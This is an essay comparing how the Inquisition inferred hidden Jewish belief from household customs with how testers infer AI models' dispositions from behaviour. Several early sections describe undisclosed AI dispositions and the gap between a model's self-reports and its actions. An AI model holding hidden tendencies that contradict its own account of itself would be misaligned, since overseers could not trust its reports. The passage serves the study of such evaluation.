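# Inferring hidden belief from outward signs: the Inquisition's evidence of secret Judaism and the testing of AI dispositions

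## Hidden belief, outward signs and the ways a sign can mislead

From the 1480s until the early nineteenth century, the church courts of the Spanish Inquisition, and later those of the Portuguese Inquisition, tried Christians suspected of secretly practising Judaism, an offence called *Judaizing*. Most people tried for it were *conversos*, meaning converts from Judaism and their descendants. Contemporaries also called them New Christians, to distinguish them from Old Christians, who had no known Jewish or Muslim ancestry. Inquisitors could not observe belief directly, so they inferred it from what neighbours and servants could see, such as what a household ate, on which day it put on clean linen and whom its children married. Some families did these things because they believed in the law of Moses, while others had inherited the customs without the belief.

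People who test artificial intelligence now make an inference of much the same form. They use a system's behaviour in tests, its training, or activity measured inside it to predict how it will act in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. It is an open question whether their reasoning has the same fault as the inquisitors'.

The comparison concerns only the method of inference. There was nothing wrong with practising Judaism in secret. A woman who lit her lamps early on a Friday evening harmed nobody, and a court that could have her burned for it had no right to judge her beliefs, whether or not it guessed them correctly. Inquisitors had no good reason to look for secret Jews, whereas people may have good reason to look for hidden tendencies in an AI system.

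### The conversos and the tribunals

Spain's large converso population began with the riots that Gampel (2017) describes in *Anti-Jewish Riots in the Crown of Aragon and the Royal Response, 1391–1392*. From June 1391 to March 1392, rioters across Castile and Aragon killed Jews or forced them to accept baptism. Melammed's *Conversas* recounts that some of the converts went on living as Jews as best they could while attending church, some lived as Christians and hoped for new opportunities, and others wavered between the two religions or followed neither. Voluntary converts joined them over the next half century. By 1500 the word "converso" covered people whose great-grandparents had accepted baptism to save their lives, people whose families had converted by choice, and many whose family histories fell between the two.

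Old Christians increasingly resented this group, and rivals used that resentment to keep conversos off city councils and out of cathedral chapters. In response, some converso intellectuals called for a regular procedure to find and punish Judaizers, a test of hidden belief that they expected to pass. Haliczer (1990), in *Inquisition and Society in the Kingdom of Valencia, 1478-1834*, explains that they hoped to end mob violence and deflect the hatred directed at all converts, sincere or not.

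The tribunal's legal foundation was a bull, or formal papal decree, that Pope Sixtus IV issued on 1 November 1478. It allowed Queen Isabella of Castile and her husband Ferdinand to choose inquisitors for Castile. Martínez Díez (1998), in *Los pontífices romanos ante la Inquisición española*, notes that they did not use this power until 17 September 1480, when they named two Dominican friars. The friars were at work in Seville by the first days of 1481, and complaints reached Rome within about a year. On 29 January 1482 the pope wrote to the monarchs that he had received reports that the two men had jailed many people unjustly, tortured them and declared them heretics without cause, but he kept both men in office. Martínez Díez leaves open how far the complaints were true, but they show that the tribunal was accused of condemning the wrong people almost from the start.

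On 31 March 1492 Ferdinand and Isabella ordered every Jew in their kingdoms to convert or leave by the end of July. Nearly a third of the remaining Jews chose baptism, by Melammed's account, and some of the exiles returned within seven years. The decree also removed the last openly practising Jews from Spain, so secret Jews lost the teachers, books and ritual slaughterers they had relied on. Many exiles had gone to Portugal, where the crown forced all Jews to be baptised in 1497. A papal bull of 23 May 1536 gave Portugal its own tribunal, according to *Tribunal do Santo Ofício*, an archival description of the court's records.

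### Why the court could try only the baptised

In Toledo in 1485, a baptised person could be burned for keeping the Jewish Sabbath, while a practising Jew who kept it committed no heresy. *A History of the Inquisition of Spain* (Lea, 1906) explains that baptism is a precondition of heresy and that the Church has no spiritual authority over the unbaptised. At a public sentencing in Valladolid in 1623, a woman on her way to be handed over for burning declared that she had never been baptised, and officials stopped the proceedings and sent her back for further inquiry.

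The rule rested on a theory of obligation that the theologian Thomas Aquinas set out in the thirteenth century in *Whether unbelievers ought to be compelled to the faith*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. Aquinas argued that nobody may force the faith on Jews who have never received it, because believing depends on the will. But he thought that accepting the faith was like making a vow, which is voluntary to make but a duty to keep, so the Church might use even physical force on people who had accepted the faith and then abandoned it.

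The analogy with a vow is a poor fit for people baptised by a mob. According to Bailey's *Muslims in Medieval Inquisitorial Thought*, the main twelfth-century collection of canon law forbade the forcible conversion of Jews and, in the same passage, forbade converts to leave Christianity. The rioters of 1391 forced Jews to convert despite this law, and the Inquisition later enforced the ban on leaving against the converts' descendants.

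Churchmen disagreed about the limits of inquisitors' jurisdiction. Nicolau Eymeric, a fourteenth-century inquisitor in Aragon, claimed authority over unbaptised Jews in some cases, such as when they invoked demons. His contemporary Felip Ribot, a Carmelite friar, held that only the baptised could be heretics. Both agreed that inquisitors had jurisdiction over converts, the people whom later tribunals tried for Judaizing.

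### What the inquisitor could not see

Heresy was a matter of what a person believed. Theologians distinguished external heresy, which shows itself in words or signs, from internal heresy, which a person never reveals by word or act and which therefore leaves no evidence. They counted an error as heresy in the full sense only if the person clung to it while knowing that the Church taught otherwise, not if it came from ignorance. To convict justly by its own standard, a court therefore had to establish two hidden facts: that the defendant held the belief, and that she knew it was forbidden.

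Conduct could be a very bad guide to belief or intention. Andrés González, a parish priest in Talavera, confessed at his trial in 1486 that he had secretly been a Jew for fourteen years. Throughout that time he said mass and heard confessions, and his parishioners watched him every week and saw a priest at work, but he lacked the inward intention that the Church thought necessary for a valid sacrament.

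Lea also records a case of the opposite kind. In 1501 inquisitors sentenced two girls, one aged ten and the other almost ten, to appear in an *auto de fe*, the public ceremony at which the Inquisition announced its judgments. The girls had confessed to fasting once or twice, and the father of one had told her not to eat pork. It is hard to tell what a child of that age believes when she avoids pork because her father told her to, but the court treated her obedience as a sign of belief.

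Melammed stresses that the tribunals looked for intent as well as outward acts, since intent showed where a person's loyalty lay. Her clearest example is the mother who came home from the font and washed the baptismal water off her infant. No Jewish law prescribes this, but the court counted it as heresy because of what it seemed to reveal about her beliefs. That inference was fairly good, since few other motives seem likely, but most of the evidence was weaker. Some women answered the charges by saying that they were simply fastidious about their cooking and housekeeping, and a woman who really was fastidious would have given the same answer as one who was not.

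Evidence of Catholic devotion did not settle the matter either. Defendants could call witnesses, including clergymen, to swear to their piety, but a competent secret Jew would also have looked pious. When a court reasons this way, good conduct does much less to clear a defendant. Yet Haliczer points out that many of those whom the Valencia tribunal tried for Judaizing considered themselves devout Catholics. Historians still dispute how many conversos were secret Jews.

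According to Bailey, inquisitors shifted over the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries from prosecuting known groups with set practices towards investigating individual suspects' inner states. He adds that inquisitors in many ways constructed the inner worlds they claimed to find. Converts drew this kind of attention more than anyone, because they were already Christians in public and only something hidden could make them anything else.

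### What a tester of AI cannot see

A developer about to release an AI system faces a different gap. Most current systems of interest are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to produce text of their own and can also operate software for a user. The developer can test a model on thousands of cases before release, but users will then put it in situations that no one tested, and the developer wants to know what it will do in them.

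Asking a model about its own dispositions is a poor way to learn how it will behave. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared what 25 models reported about themselves with the advice they gave. The researchers took statements from established psychological questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", and reworded the usable ones as tendencies in giving advice. From these they built 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with one course of action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. The models answered in their own words, and another model classified each answer by the action it favoured. The self-reports predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option.

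These were social dilemmas with little at stake, and the instructions made the models choose a side where they might otherwise have hedged. The mismatch also does not show that any model was hiding something, because small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, and a questionnaire item is a very different prompt from a user describing a problem. The experiment does show that a model's description of itself is one more piece of behaviour, which needs checking against its other behaviour.

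Taubenfeld and colleagues use the word "disposition" for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts, and they set aside the question of whether models have feelings. The word can also be used more broadly, still leaving that question aside. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. When we call a wine glass in a cupboard fragile, we are predicting what would happen if someone dropped it. Similarly, a model might have a disposition to approve any payment that a user describes as urgent, even if it has never received such a request. An *undisclosed* disposition is one that the developer does not know about and that is missing from, or contradicted by, the model's description of itself. The term does not imply that the model has beliefs of the kind a person has or wishes to conceal anything, since training may have produced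 the tendency without producing an accurate description of it.

The inquisitor cared about belief for its own sake and used conduct as evidence of it, so a secret Jew who behaved as a perfect Catholic until death was still a heretic in his eyes. Someone testing an AI system cares about what the system does, and a disposition that would never affect its conduct under any conditions is not a disposition. A tester who can set up the right conditions can therefore watch for the result, but the conditions that matter most, such as real control over other people's money, may be the hardest to stage.

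### Terms for judging a sign

The same few terms describe both problems and can be illustrated with examples from a school. Suppose a head teacher wants to know which pupils smoke but cannot follow them around all day, and so starts smelling their coats.

A *sign* is an observable fact used as evidence of something nobody can observe directly, as the smell of tobacco on a pupil's coat is used as evidence that the pupil smokes. A *confound* is another cause that produces the sign without the hidden trait, such as a father who smokes in the kitchen where the coats hang. The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the hidden trait, here the share of all pupils at the school who smoke.

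The *hit rate* is the share of people with the trait who show the sign, such as the share of pupils who smoke whose coats smell of smoke. The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the trait who show the sign, such as the share of non-smoking pupils whose coats smell of smoke. The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how far the sign should move an opinion. If smokers' and non-smokers' coats smell equally often, the ratio is 1, and the head can't learn from the smell whether a pupil smokes.

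People easily mistake the false-positive rate for the *share of wrong accusations*, which is the share of people flagged by the sign who lack the trait. In the school, that is the share of pupils with smelly coats who don't smoke. The two numbers can differ greatly. If hardly any pupils smoke, most of the pupils the head accuses may be innocent, even if very few non-smokers have smelly coats.

The *reference group* is the group of people without the trait in whom a sign's false-positive rate is measured. A poorly chosen group can make a bad sign look reliable. If the head checks only non-smokers from smoke-free homes, almost none of their coats will smell. Non-smokers whose parents smoke will have coats that smell far more often, and they are the pupils the test is likely to accuse wrongly. An inquisitor who found a custom damning because Old Christians never kept it was making the same mistake.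 He needed to know how often sincere Catholics raised in converso homes kept it.

*Ground truth* is knowledge of who has the trait, obtained independently of the sign being tested. A saliva test for traces of nicotine would come close to providing it, if the head tested pupils regardless of how their coats smelled. A boy's confession would not provide it if the head had threatened to expel him because of how his coat smelled.

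## How the Inquisition turned customs into charges

A new tribunal began by asking people to accuse themselves. The inquisitors preached a sermon and published an *Edict of Grace*, which promised lenient treatment to anyone who confessed to heresy within a set number of days. The court at Ciudad Real, a small town in Castile, opened with such an offer on 14 September 1483 (Beinart 2026, *The Spanish Inquisition and a Converso Community in Extremadura*). The inquisitors announced that many residents who called themselves Christians kept the law of Moses, and gave them thirty days to come forward. They waited another thirty days, then started proceedings against people who had not come forward, especially those who had fled.

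María González came forward on 9 October. She said that her husband had been a good Christian when they married but had taken up Jewish ceremonies about sixteen years before. He had beaten her to make her stop spinning on Saturdays, cook Saturday's food on Friday and eat meat that did not come from the butcher. He later left town, and she refused to go with him. She admitted that she still sometimes did not spin on Saturdays after he had gone. When she confessed this to her parish priest, he told her to spin, and she said she had done so ever since. She died at the stake on 23 February 1484.

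González gave the inquisitors a list of acts and a reason for them other than belief. Her idle Saturdays after her husband left are harder to interpret, since they fit both a secret Jew and a woman slow to drop a habit. Coming forward did not save her. *The Trial of Faith in the Spanish Inquisition* (Dedieu and Knutsen, 2023) explains that inquisitors could reuse what they learned in lenient proceedings as evidence against alleged accomplices, or against the person who had confessed if the confession later proved incomplete.

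The court moved to Toledo in 1485, and the following year it *reconciled* thousands of conversos there, meaning it readmitted them to the Church after they renounced their errors. *Pure Blood Statutes in Sixteenth Century Toledo* describes one of them, a cloth merchant named Gutierre de Santo Domingo. The accusations against him included lighting candles on Friday night, eating unleavened bread, wearing clean clothes on Saturday and blessing his children in a Jewish manner.

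### The Edict of Faith and its list of customs

Inquisitors used a different document, the *Edict of Faith*, to make everyone else report what they knew. In 1500 the head of the Spanish Inquisition ordered inquisitors to tour their districts every year and publish a general edict in each town, calling on anyone who knew of heresy to reveal it. Publication later became a yearly event in Lent.

Some versions said little about Judaism. The edict that opened the Mexican tribunal in 1571 referred to the ceremonies of the "dead law of Moses" without describing any. Others went into great detail, and a Mexican edict of 1650 is a good example. Sokol's *Nos los Inquisidores contra la heretica pravedad, y Apostasia*, a bookseller's description of a surviving copy, summarises the customs that Christians had to look out for:

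- **Sabbath:** wearing clean clothes, using no lamps, and preparing a feast on Friday evening.
- **Food:** washing the blood from meat, and eating meat during Lent.
- **Prayer and belief:** praying in Hebrew, reciting the Psalms without the Christian verse that Catholics add at the end, visiting one another in the evening with a ceremony of blessing, and denying the coming of Christ.
- **Birth:** circumcising babies, keeping a mother away from church for forty days, and setting out a basin with gold, barley, wheat and other things.
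- **Death:** washing the body in hot water and shaving the beard.

These acts are very unequal as evidence. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a baptised family in Mexico City to circumcise a son or pray in Hebrew. But Catholic mothers also commonly stayed away from church after a birth until a priest had blessed them, often at about forty days, and people put on clean shirts for many reasons. Dedieu and Knutsen stress that inquisitors knew this. The inquisitors' manuals treated the listed acts as possible signs of heresy, which also required knowledge and intention. Judges were supposed to weigh the acts later, but parishioners had only the list to go by.

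### The duty to denounce

On the Saturday before the edict was read, officials proclaimed that everyone over the age of twelve, or fourteen in some versions, had to attend. The priest interrupted mass to read the edict slowly and loudly, then explained that people had six days to report what they knew of the living and the dead, even if somebody else had already reported it. At a later service, the clergy draped the cross in black, cursed the eating, drinking, waking and sleeping of everyone who had kept silent, and put out burning torches in the holy water.

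An edict from Valencia in March 1512, quoted in Parnaseo's *Nos lo doctor Andreas de Palacio inquisidor contra la heretica e apostatica*, ends with a warning that people who know of heresy and fail to denounce it are excommunicated, and that their confessors cannot absolve them. A devout servant who had seen her mistress wash the blood from meat therefore had to choose between protecting her mistress and keeping her own access to the sacraments.

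The duty applied within marriages too. In 1581 two men, one after the other, accused themselves of telling their wives that sex outside marriage was no sin. The tribunal sent for the wives, who confirmed it. The husbands had probably confessed because they realized their wives might report them first.

The edict also changed what people thought worth reporting. The day after it was read in Madrid on 4 September 1569, Hans de Evalo went to the inquisitor to denounce two members of the royal guard. He had known about their conduct for some time and had thought nothing of it until he heard the edict. By Dedieu's count, 26 percent of denouncers in Toledo referred in some way to an edict of faith. The edict's influence may have been larger, since witnesses could have learned from it what to look for without mentioning it in their testimony.

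The readings did not work everywhere. An inquisitor who toured parts of Catalonia in 1578 complained that they had not made people willing to denounce anyone. In Mexico, according to Sokol, quarrels between inquisitors and viceroys stopped the readings for several years between 1620 and 1640.

Where the edict did work, a maid could report which day the family changed its linen, but she usually had no way of knowing why, and the edict did not require her to find out. She also had little reason to report clean linen on a Saturday in an Old Christian house, where nobody would think it meant anything. The tribunals therefore accumulated records of customs in suspect households and hardly any of the same customs elsewhere. Nobody could have calculated a false-positive rate from such records.

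People with a grudge could also use the published list. Wolf's *Jews in the Canary Islands* (1926) describes a 1524 edict that set out Jewish customs at great length, and says the edict helped gossips and informers to detect heretics or to invent charges against people they resented. An accuser who had heard such an edict knew which details would be believable, and the tribunal would keep the accuser's name secret.

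### From denunciation to sentence

The tribunal recorded the accusation and looked for further testimony. The inquisitors were mostly lawyers, so they relied on theologians, called *calificadores*, to say whether the reported words or acts pointed to heresy and how serious it was. The inquisitors then decided whether to arrest the accused. The requirements for opening a trial grew over time, and from the mid-seventeenth century inquisitors increasingly closed files before trial (Congreso del Perú, 2012).

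An arrested suspect went into the tribunal's secret prison, where the inquisitors could keep her alone for as long as they liked and call her to a hearing whenever they chose. They began by asking about her ancestry. From about 1540 they also usually had her tell her life story and recite her prayers. Next the prosecutor read the formal accusation, which customarily ended with a demand for torture. The court read her the testimony only after this, leaving out the witnesses' names, and she could then answer it. Finally the inquisitors met with legal advisers and a representative of the bishop to vote on a sentence. A case could return to an earlier stage when new evidence turned up, and the Suprema, the Inquisition's governing council in Madrid, could intervene.

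The trial of Diego Redondo in Toledo in 1579 gives some idea of how this felt. His alleged offence was saying that sex between unmarried people was no sin. He denied it at first, then confessed when he heard the accusation, which included a demand for torture. He retracted the confession when he heard the testimony of five witnesses. He said he had confessed out of fear, that he did not know whether he had confessed, and that if he had, he must have been out of his mind. The judges did not know what to make of him and passed the case to the Suprema, which had him hear his sentence at mass and exiled him for two years.

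### How judges tried to prove a crime of thought

Early modern courts proved ordinary crimes by comparing testimony about events at a particular time and place. If two witnesses agreed that a man had stabbed his neighbour on the bridge, their agreement counted as proof. Heresy was a matter of belief, which witnesses could not observe directly. If two maids agreed about the Friday cooking, their testimony could establish how the food was prepared but not what the household believed.

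Dedieu and Knutsen reconstructed how inquisitors judged suspicious acts from the manuals inquisitors wrote for their own use and the legal treatises those manuals cite. They checked the manuals against dozens of trials and several thousand case summaries, and found the same concepts and vocabulary in all of them. Since any suspicious act might have come from ignorance, fear, confusion, drink or anger, judges worked with degrees of suspicion.

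The setting of an act could raise or lower suspicion. One manual of moral theology held that eating a little meat on a forbidden day did not show heresy, because people usually did it out of gluttony. Eating it with known Protestants looked worse. Suspicion also depended on how close the error came to the centre of Catholic doctrine, and whether it was typical of a known heresy. So many people in Spain shouted "I renounce God!" without being heretics that judges did not ordinarily treat it as a sign of heresy.

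Dedieu and Knutsen think inquisitors gave the most weight to who the defendant was. When a man failed to take off his hat before a holy image, inquisitors read it as Protestantism in a foreigner, Judaism in a converso and Islam in a *morisco*, a convert from Islam or a descendant of one. In 1622 the Suprema reviewed Antonio Díaz's trial for Judaism at Cuenca and remarked that the judges should have tortured him, "especially since he was a Portuguese and a beggar". Many Portuguese of Jewish descent had moved to Spain, so judges thought a Portuguese defendant more likely to be a Judaizer and also found the evidence against him more damning.

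If secret Judaism really was more common among these immigrants, a judge had some reason to start from a higher base rate. But that didn't justify giving an inherited custom extra weight as evidence, because sincere Catholics from converso families were also more likely than Old Christians to have grown up with it.

The degree of suspicion shaped the sentence. Except where it dropped the case or burned the defendant, the court usually required an *abjuration*, a formal oath renouncing heresy. Dedieu and Knutsen distinguish these outcomes:

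| Outcome | What the judges had concluded | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension, acquittal or a minor penance | The evidence failed, or the conditions for heresy were missing | No judicial punishment |
| Abjuration *de levi*, on light suspicion | The matter was minor and heretical intention doubtful | Penance and punishment, sometimes whipping or the galleys |
| Abjuration *de vehementi*, on strong suspicion | The matter was serious, such as Judaism, but proof was incomplete and the defendant wished to live as a Catholic | Severe punishment and penance |
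| Reconciliation | Heresy was proved, and the defendant confessed fully and repented | Loss of property, imprisonment and penance |
| *Relaxation*, or handing over to the secular authorities | Heresy was proved, and the defendant had relapsed or did not convincingly repent | Loss of property and death by fire |

A court could flog a man without finding that he was a heretic. A proven heretic who repented might even get a lighter punishment than someone under suspicion.

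### Repentance and the "pitiless judges"

That odd result makes more sense if the trial had a second purpose. Lea, whose history shaped the subject for a century, called the inquisitors "pitiless judges", and later historians often dismissed the inquisitors' talk of mercy as hypocrisy. But in the Spanish part of a database covering about 100,000 Spanish and Portuguese trials, Dedieu and Knutsen found far more reprimands, small fines, suspended cases and other light outcomes than they could explain. They concluded that inquisitors ran two trials at once, one to establish a judicial truth (what the defendant had done and how far it amounted to heresy) and the other to establish a penitential truth (whether the defendant regretted it and wanted to return to the Church).

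*Confession* meant different things in the judicial and penitential trials. In the judicial trial, a defendant confessed by admitting the facts, for instance that she had fasted on a certain day. In the penitential trial, she had to admit the heretical intention behind the fast and show that she had given it up. Inquisitors looked for tears and sorrowful words as evidence of this. They were again inferring a hidden state from outward signs, but now the defendant had a strong reason to produce those signs.

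This corrects Lea. The light sentences were part of the system and had a theory behind them, rather than being lapses by unusually kind judges. But the material dates from the mid-sixteenth century to the late eighteenth, so it leaves out the Inquisition's first seventy years, including the court that burned María González. Dedieu and Knutsen also say that the preference for mercy held only without political interference, and that individual inquisitors could override it. The mercy was not gentle either, since long solitary confinement was useful to the court because exhausted prisoners were readier to confess and convert.

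The court's mercy was for people who repented, and an innocent defendant had nothing to repent of. If the court thought the evidence sufficient and she kept denying the charge, she became a *negativo*, an impenitent heretic to be burned under the rules, however often she swore that she was a Catholic. She could save herself by confessing to a heresy she had never held. Francisco Peña, a leading authority on inquisitorial law, decided that a good Catholic could never do this, even to escape the fire, and that she would die a martyr if she was burned.

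### Where an innocent explanation could enter

An innocent explanation could help a suspect most before arrest, when the theologians might decide that her conduct did not point to heresy. But she was not there to give one, so unless a witness happened to mention her reasons, the theologians had to imagine them.

A defendant on trial could plead ignorance, since an honest mistake about doctrine was not heresy in the full sense. Thousands of case summaries record defendants who showed that they were ignorant, and often simple-minded too, which reduced their guilt but did not always remove it. Most had been accused over things they had said. The plea failed if every Catholic had to know the point in question, if the defendant could easily have learned better, or if she persisted after correction. It worked well for Protestant sailors and soldiers who had never encountered Catholicism at home.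 A converso woman who had gone to mass all her life was in a worse position. Reciting her prayers perfectly made her look like a good Catholic, but it also made it harder for her to claim that she did not know what the Church taught.

The plea of ignorance did not fit inherited custom well. A woman who changed the linen on Saturdays because her mother had done so had no mistaken belief to excuse as ignorance. She had to persuade the judges that no belief lay behind the act, and her evidence was mostly her own word.

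Other excuses concerned the defendant's state of mind. Drunkenness or anger could be an effective defence for rash words, and joking helped, though the speaker might still have to do penance. Insanity could end a case. At Llerena in 1613 the inquisitors decided that a widow named María Luisa was insane, suspended her trial and "told her to go where she wanted". These excuses were of little use against a charge of keeping household customs every week for twenty years.

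She could also attack the testimony. If she showed only that it was too weak, the court might suspend the case, which it could reopen later. If she proved it false, the court acquitted her and closed the case for good. Proving it false meant rebutting anonymous witnesses about events that might be many years old.

Even proof of innocence might not clear someone who had already confessed. An inquisitor writing in about 1640 recalled a Frenchman at Zaragoza in 1628 who had confessed to having been Lutheran, then said the confession was false and proved that he and his father were Catholics. The inquisitor voted to have him burned. The Suprema ordered torture instead, and the man endured it without confessing. His judges then made him abjure on strong suspicion, had him publicly shamed and banished him from Spain for life.

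## Food and household habits as evidence of secret Judaism

In 1593 the Granada tribunal held an *auto de fe* for people accused of Judaizing. In *El auto de fe de 1593 a la luz del judaismo*, Bel Bravo (1982) counted the charges in the official account. Jewish dietary laws and the keeping of the Sabbath each came up in almost 80 percent of the cases. Ritual washing came up much less often, which she suggests was because people did it in private.

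The count shows the charges against the accused, not how many secret Jews kept the diet. Food was also seldom the only charge. The same people were accused of fasting, or of believing in one God and not in the Son, and many entries record that a relative or friend had taught them the rule. According to her entry, Beatriz de Alarcón had avoided bacon and squid in order to keep "the old law of God". That motive made her diet heresy, and the court could learn of it only from her or from somebody she had confided in. Without it, the court had only the customs, all of which had other possible causes.

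### Pork, hare and fish without scales

Leviticus allows the meat of animals that both chew the cud and have split hooves, which excludes pigs, hares and rabbits. Water creatures must have fins and scales, so eels, squid and shellfish are forbidden. The rule about scales appears in 28 of the Granada cases.

The most common innocent reason for refusing bacon was probably dislike. Someone who grew up in a house where nobody cooked pork may find it revolting as an adult, whatever she believes by then. Strong dislikes were not limited to conversos. The Catholic scholar Erasmus hated fish so much that he had a dispensation to eat forbidden foods on fast days. Jewish tradition also distinguished taste from obedience. Bel Bravo quotes an ancient rabbinic commentary which held that a man should say he would like pork but the Law forbids it, rather than say he dislikes it. By that standard, a woman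 who refused bacon because it disgusted her was not keeping the Law of Moses.

Several of the accused at Granada gave health reasons for avoiding certain foods. Luisa Ramírez avoided any pot with bacon in it and said she had a touch of asthma. Leonor de Silva also mentioned asthma, and Mencía de Ávila would not drink the broth because she had palsy. Bel Bravo treats these explanations as pretexts, and they do seem weak. Asthma does not explain why Ramírez also soaked her meat to draw out the blood, kept suet out of the pot and refused game because it was bloody.

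Upbringing, however, could explain all of these habits. A mother who taught her daughter to leave out the bacon would usually have taught her to soak the meat as well. Because one innocent cause could produce all the signs, together they are not much stronger evidence than one alone. They would be much stronger if each needed its own innocent explanation, since it would then take several coincidences to produce them all. An inquisitor who treated the bacon, the blood and the suet as separate proofs was therefore counting the effects of one upbringing several times.

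### Blood and fat

Deuteronomy forbids eating blood on the ground that the blood is the life, and Leviticus forbids the fat of cattle, sheep and goats. An observant cook therefore soaked or salted her meat, trimmed the fat and cut out the sciatic nerve, which Genesis forbids. She also needed meat from an animal killed in the prescribed way, with a clean cut to the throat.

A cook with no religious purpose had reasons to do some of this, since meat from the market could arrive bloody and dirty, and sheep suet had a strong, unpleasant smell. Cutting out a particular nerve is harder to explain as cleanliness, but a servant glancing across the kitchen might report both jobs as "cleaning the meat".

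Barnett (2021), in *Food and Religious Identities in the Venetian Inquisition, ca. 1560–ca. 1640*, describes a witness who reported that Gaspar Ribiera, an elderly Portuguese merchant in Venice, often killed his own chickens with a special knife. The witness described the cut but, unusually, admitted not knowing the reason for it, saying "I do not know whether he did this to make it tastier" or to follow Jewish rites. Most witnesses against conversos likewise did not know the reasons for the habits they reported.

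### Friday's pot

Jewish law forbids work, including lighting a fire, on the Sabbath, which runs from Friday evening to Saturday evening. Spanish Jews therefore prepared *adafina*, a casserole usually made of chickpeas, spices and lamb, on Friday afternoon. They left it on the coals overnight so that they could eat a hot meal on Saturday without cooking.

Allan (2013), in *An Elusive Minimal Pair*, points out that Spaniards still eat *cocido*, which she describes as essentially adafina with pork. Christians had adopted the dish, and people who ate it could also change religion. A converso family might go on making the stew and start adding bacon, or leave the bacon out because they preferred it that way. An Old Christian neighbour might use much the same ingredients.

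The Sabbath meal differed from other meals in how and when people cooked it, so a pot of chickpeas on a Tuesday was not evidence of secret Judaism. But Catholics gave up meat on Fridays, so a pot of lamb put on the coals on Friday afternoon was probably not for that night's supper. If this happened every week and nobody in the house lit a fire on Saturday, a neighbour had reason to wonder whether the family was keeping the Sabbath.

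People did not always distinguish foods connected with Jewish observance from foods they merely associated with Jews. In a poem of 1470, the Count of Paredes mocked a converso poet by imagining that whatever he touched in a church turned Jewish. An altar became a bowl of adafina, and the plate for the communion bread became a casserole of aubergines. Adafina was connected with the Sabbath, but aubergines had no special place in Jewish law. Christians had come to think of them as something Jews ate, although they were also used in ordinary Spanish cooking.

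### Clean linen

The Sabbath was a feast day as well as a day of rest, when Jews visited one another and put on their better clothes. The charges against Joana de Rojas at Granada included wearing a clean shirt and clean clothes on Saturdays.

Changing into a clean shirt on Saturday was the weakest of the common signs, because people of any faith change their shirts and some will happen to do it that day. A family might change on Saturday because the washing was dry by then, because a grandmother had always done so, or because they changed every day. To learn anything from a clean shirt on Saturday, a court had to know what the same person wore on other days, and the edicts did not call for reports about those.

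### What Pulgar thought the daughters knew

Hernando del Pulgar, a royal secretary of converso descent, made the argument from upbringing while the first tribunal was still new. He wrote about the persecution in Seville to Cardinal Pedro González de Mendoza, the city's archbishop. Jiménez Monteserín, in *Quemar todos estos sería cosa crudelíssima*, publishes an early copy of the letter and dates the original to about 1481.

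Pulgar accepted that some of the conversos were wicked, but he thought most merely followed the wicked ones and would have followed good people if there had been any. He believed that Andalusia had ten thousand or more girls aged ten to twenty who had never left home and whose only religious teaching was what they saw their parents do there. Burning them all, he wrote, would be extremely cruel, and also difficult, because they would flee in despair to places where nobody could ever correct them. He wrote that two earlier bishops had made better Christians with their water than the men in Seville would make with their fire. He wanted the crown to send respected people, some of them conversos, to teach by word and example.

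The seclusion was real, though the number was a guess and no girl can literally have spent twenty years indoors. In 1484 a church synod at Cuenca ordered Christians to take or send daughters over ten to mass, normally every week. Jiménez Monteserín infers that many families, Old Christian as well as New, had been keeping their girls at home, probably for modesty. A girl kept at home learned her mother's habits, which were Christian in Old Christian families but might not be in converso ones.

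Pulgar's argument shows that the girls had had little chance to learn anything other than what their mothers told them, which was grounds for a plea of ignorance. It does not quite show that they had no Jewish beliefs, since some of them must have believed their mothers.

An anonymous critic answered that ignorance of the faith excuses nobody, least of all people who called themselves Christians, dressed as Christians and could hear the church bells. He added that they hid in order to Judaize. His point about hiding has some force, because people do not usually conceal a mere preference in food. If a woman in the 1460s sent the servants out before she trimmed the meat, she probably knew that the trimming meant something. Hiding proved much less once the Inquisition had arrived, because anyone who soaked her meat then had good reason to hide it, whatever she believed.

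### Households that kept the Law

Some conversos did keep the Law of Moses through food, and there is good evidence of this at Ciudad Real. The town had been without a Jewish community since at least 1412. Yet several witnesses told the tribunal that, in the decades before it arrived, groups of conversas had prepared the Sabbath meal on Friday afternoons and then bathed together in cold water. They then gathered to read prayers and eat in the houses of people such as Sancho de Ciudad, who led the town's secret Jews.

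The town butcher testified that Sancho sold live sheep to the conversos. Several converso men killed the animals, though no practising Jews can have been there to train them. Sancho kept the dietary rules so strictly that he ate apart from other New Christians. His wife, María Díaz, was the religious leader of the town's conversas. One converso recalled that she had sent him to a silversmith's house for meat. If the silversmith had none, he was to try a slaughterer called Panpan, and if Panpan had none, he was to bring back fish, which needs no ritual slaughter. A former servant said that Díaz baked unleavened bread for Passover in her own oven, at a time when most women paid to use a shared one. The couple did not appear for trial, so the court convicted them and burned them in effigy.

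Witnesses had reasons to lie, as Allan stresses, and the court could punish them if it thought their testimony incomplete. But here a butcher, a servant and a fellow converso described different parts of the same arrangement, which took trouble and money. A woman might trim fat only because her mother did, but she would not send to a silversmith for meat instead of the public butcher, and then go without meat altogether, merely out of habit.

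### The trial of Juan González Pintado

Juan González Pintado said in his own favour that Sancho de Ciudad, whom he knew, would not eat with him. Pintado was a town councillor of Ciudad Real, aged about 67. He had left for the royal court at thirteen, stayed for forty years and served two kings as a secretary. When the tribunal arrived in 1483, he was among the first to come forward. He confessed to nothing, explained some acts that might look suspicious, and denounced acquaintances as Judaizers.

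The court charged him on 29 November 1483. The prosecutor alleged that he had refused a chicken because it had been killed improperly, and that he let others cook his Saturday food on Friday. He had also allegedly eaten eggs and meat in Lent, and bought ritually slaughtered meat from Alfonso de Ferrera and had it trimmed in the Jewish way.

In his defence, he said he habitually ate rabbit, hare, bacon, eel, lamprey, shrimp, octopus and conger eel, and partridge regardless of how it had died. He drew up twelve questions for his witnesses, and in the first he asked them to confirm that he had eaten these foods at court with his servants, like any other Catholic. Servants were more useful witnesses than the kings he had dined with, because they saw his ordinary meals and because the early trials relied heavily on servants' testimony against their employers.

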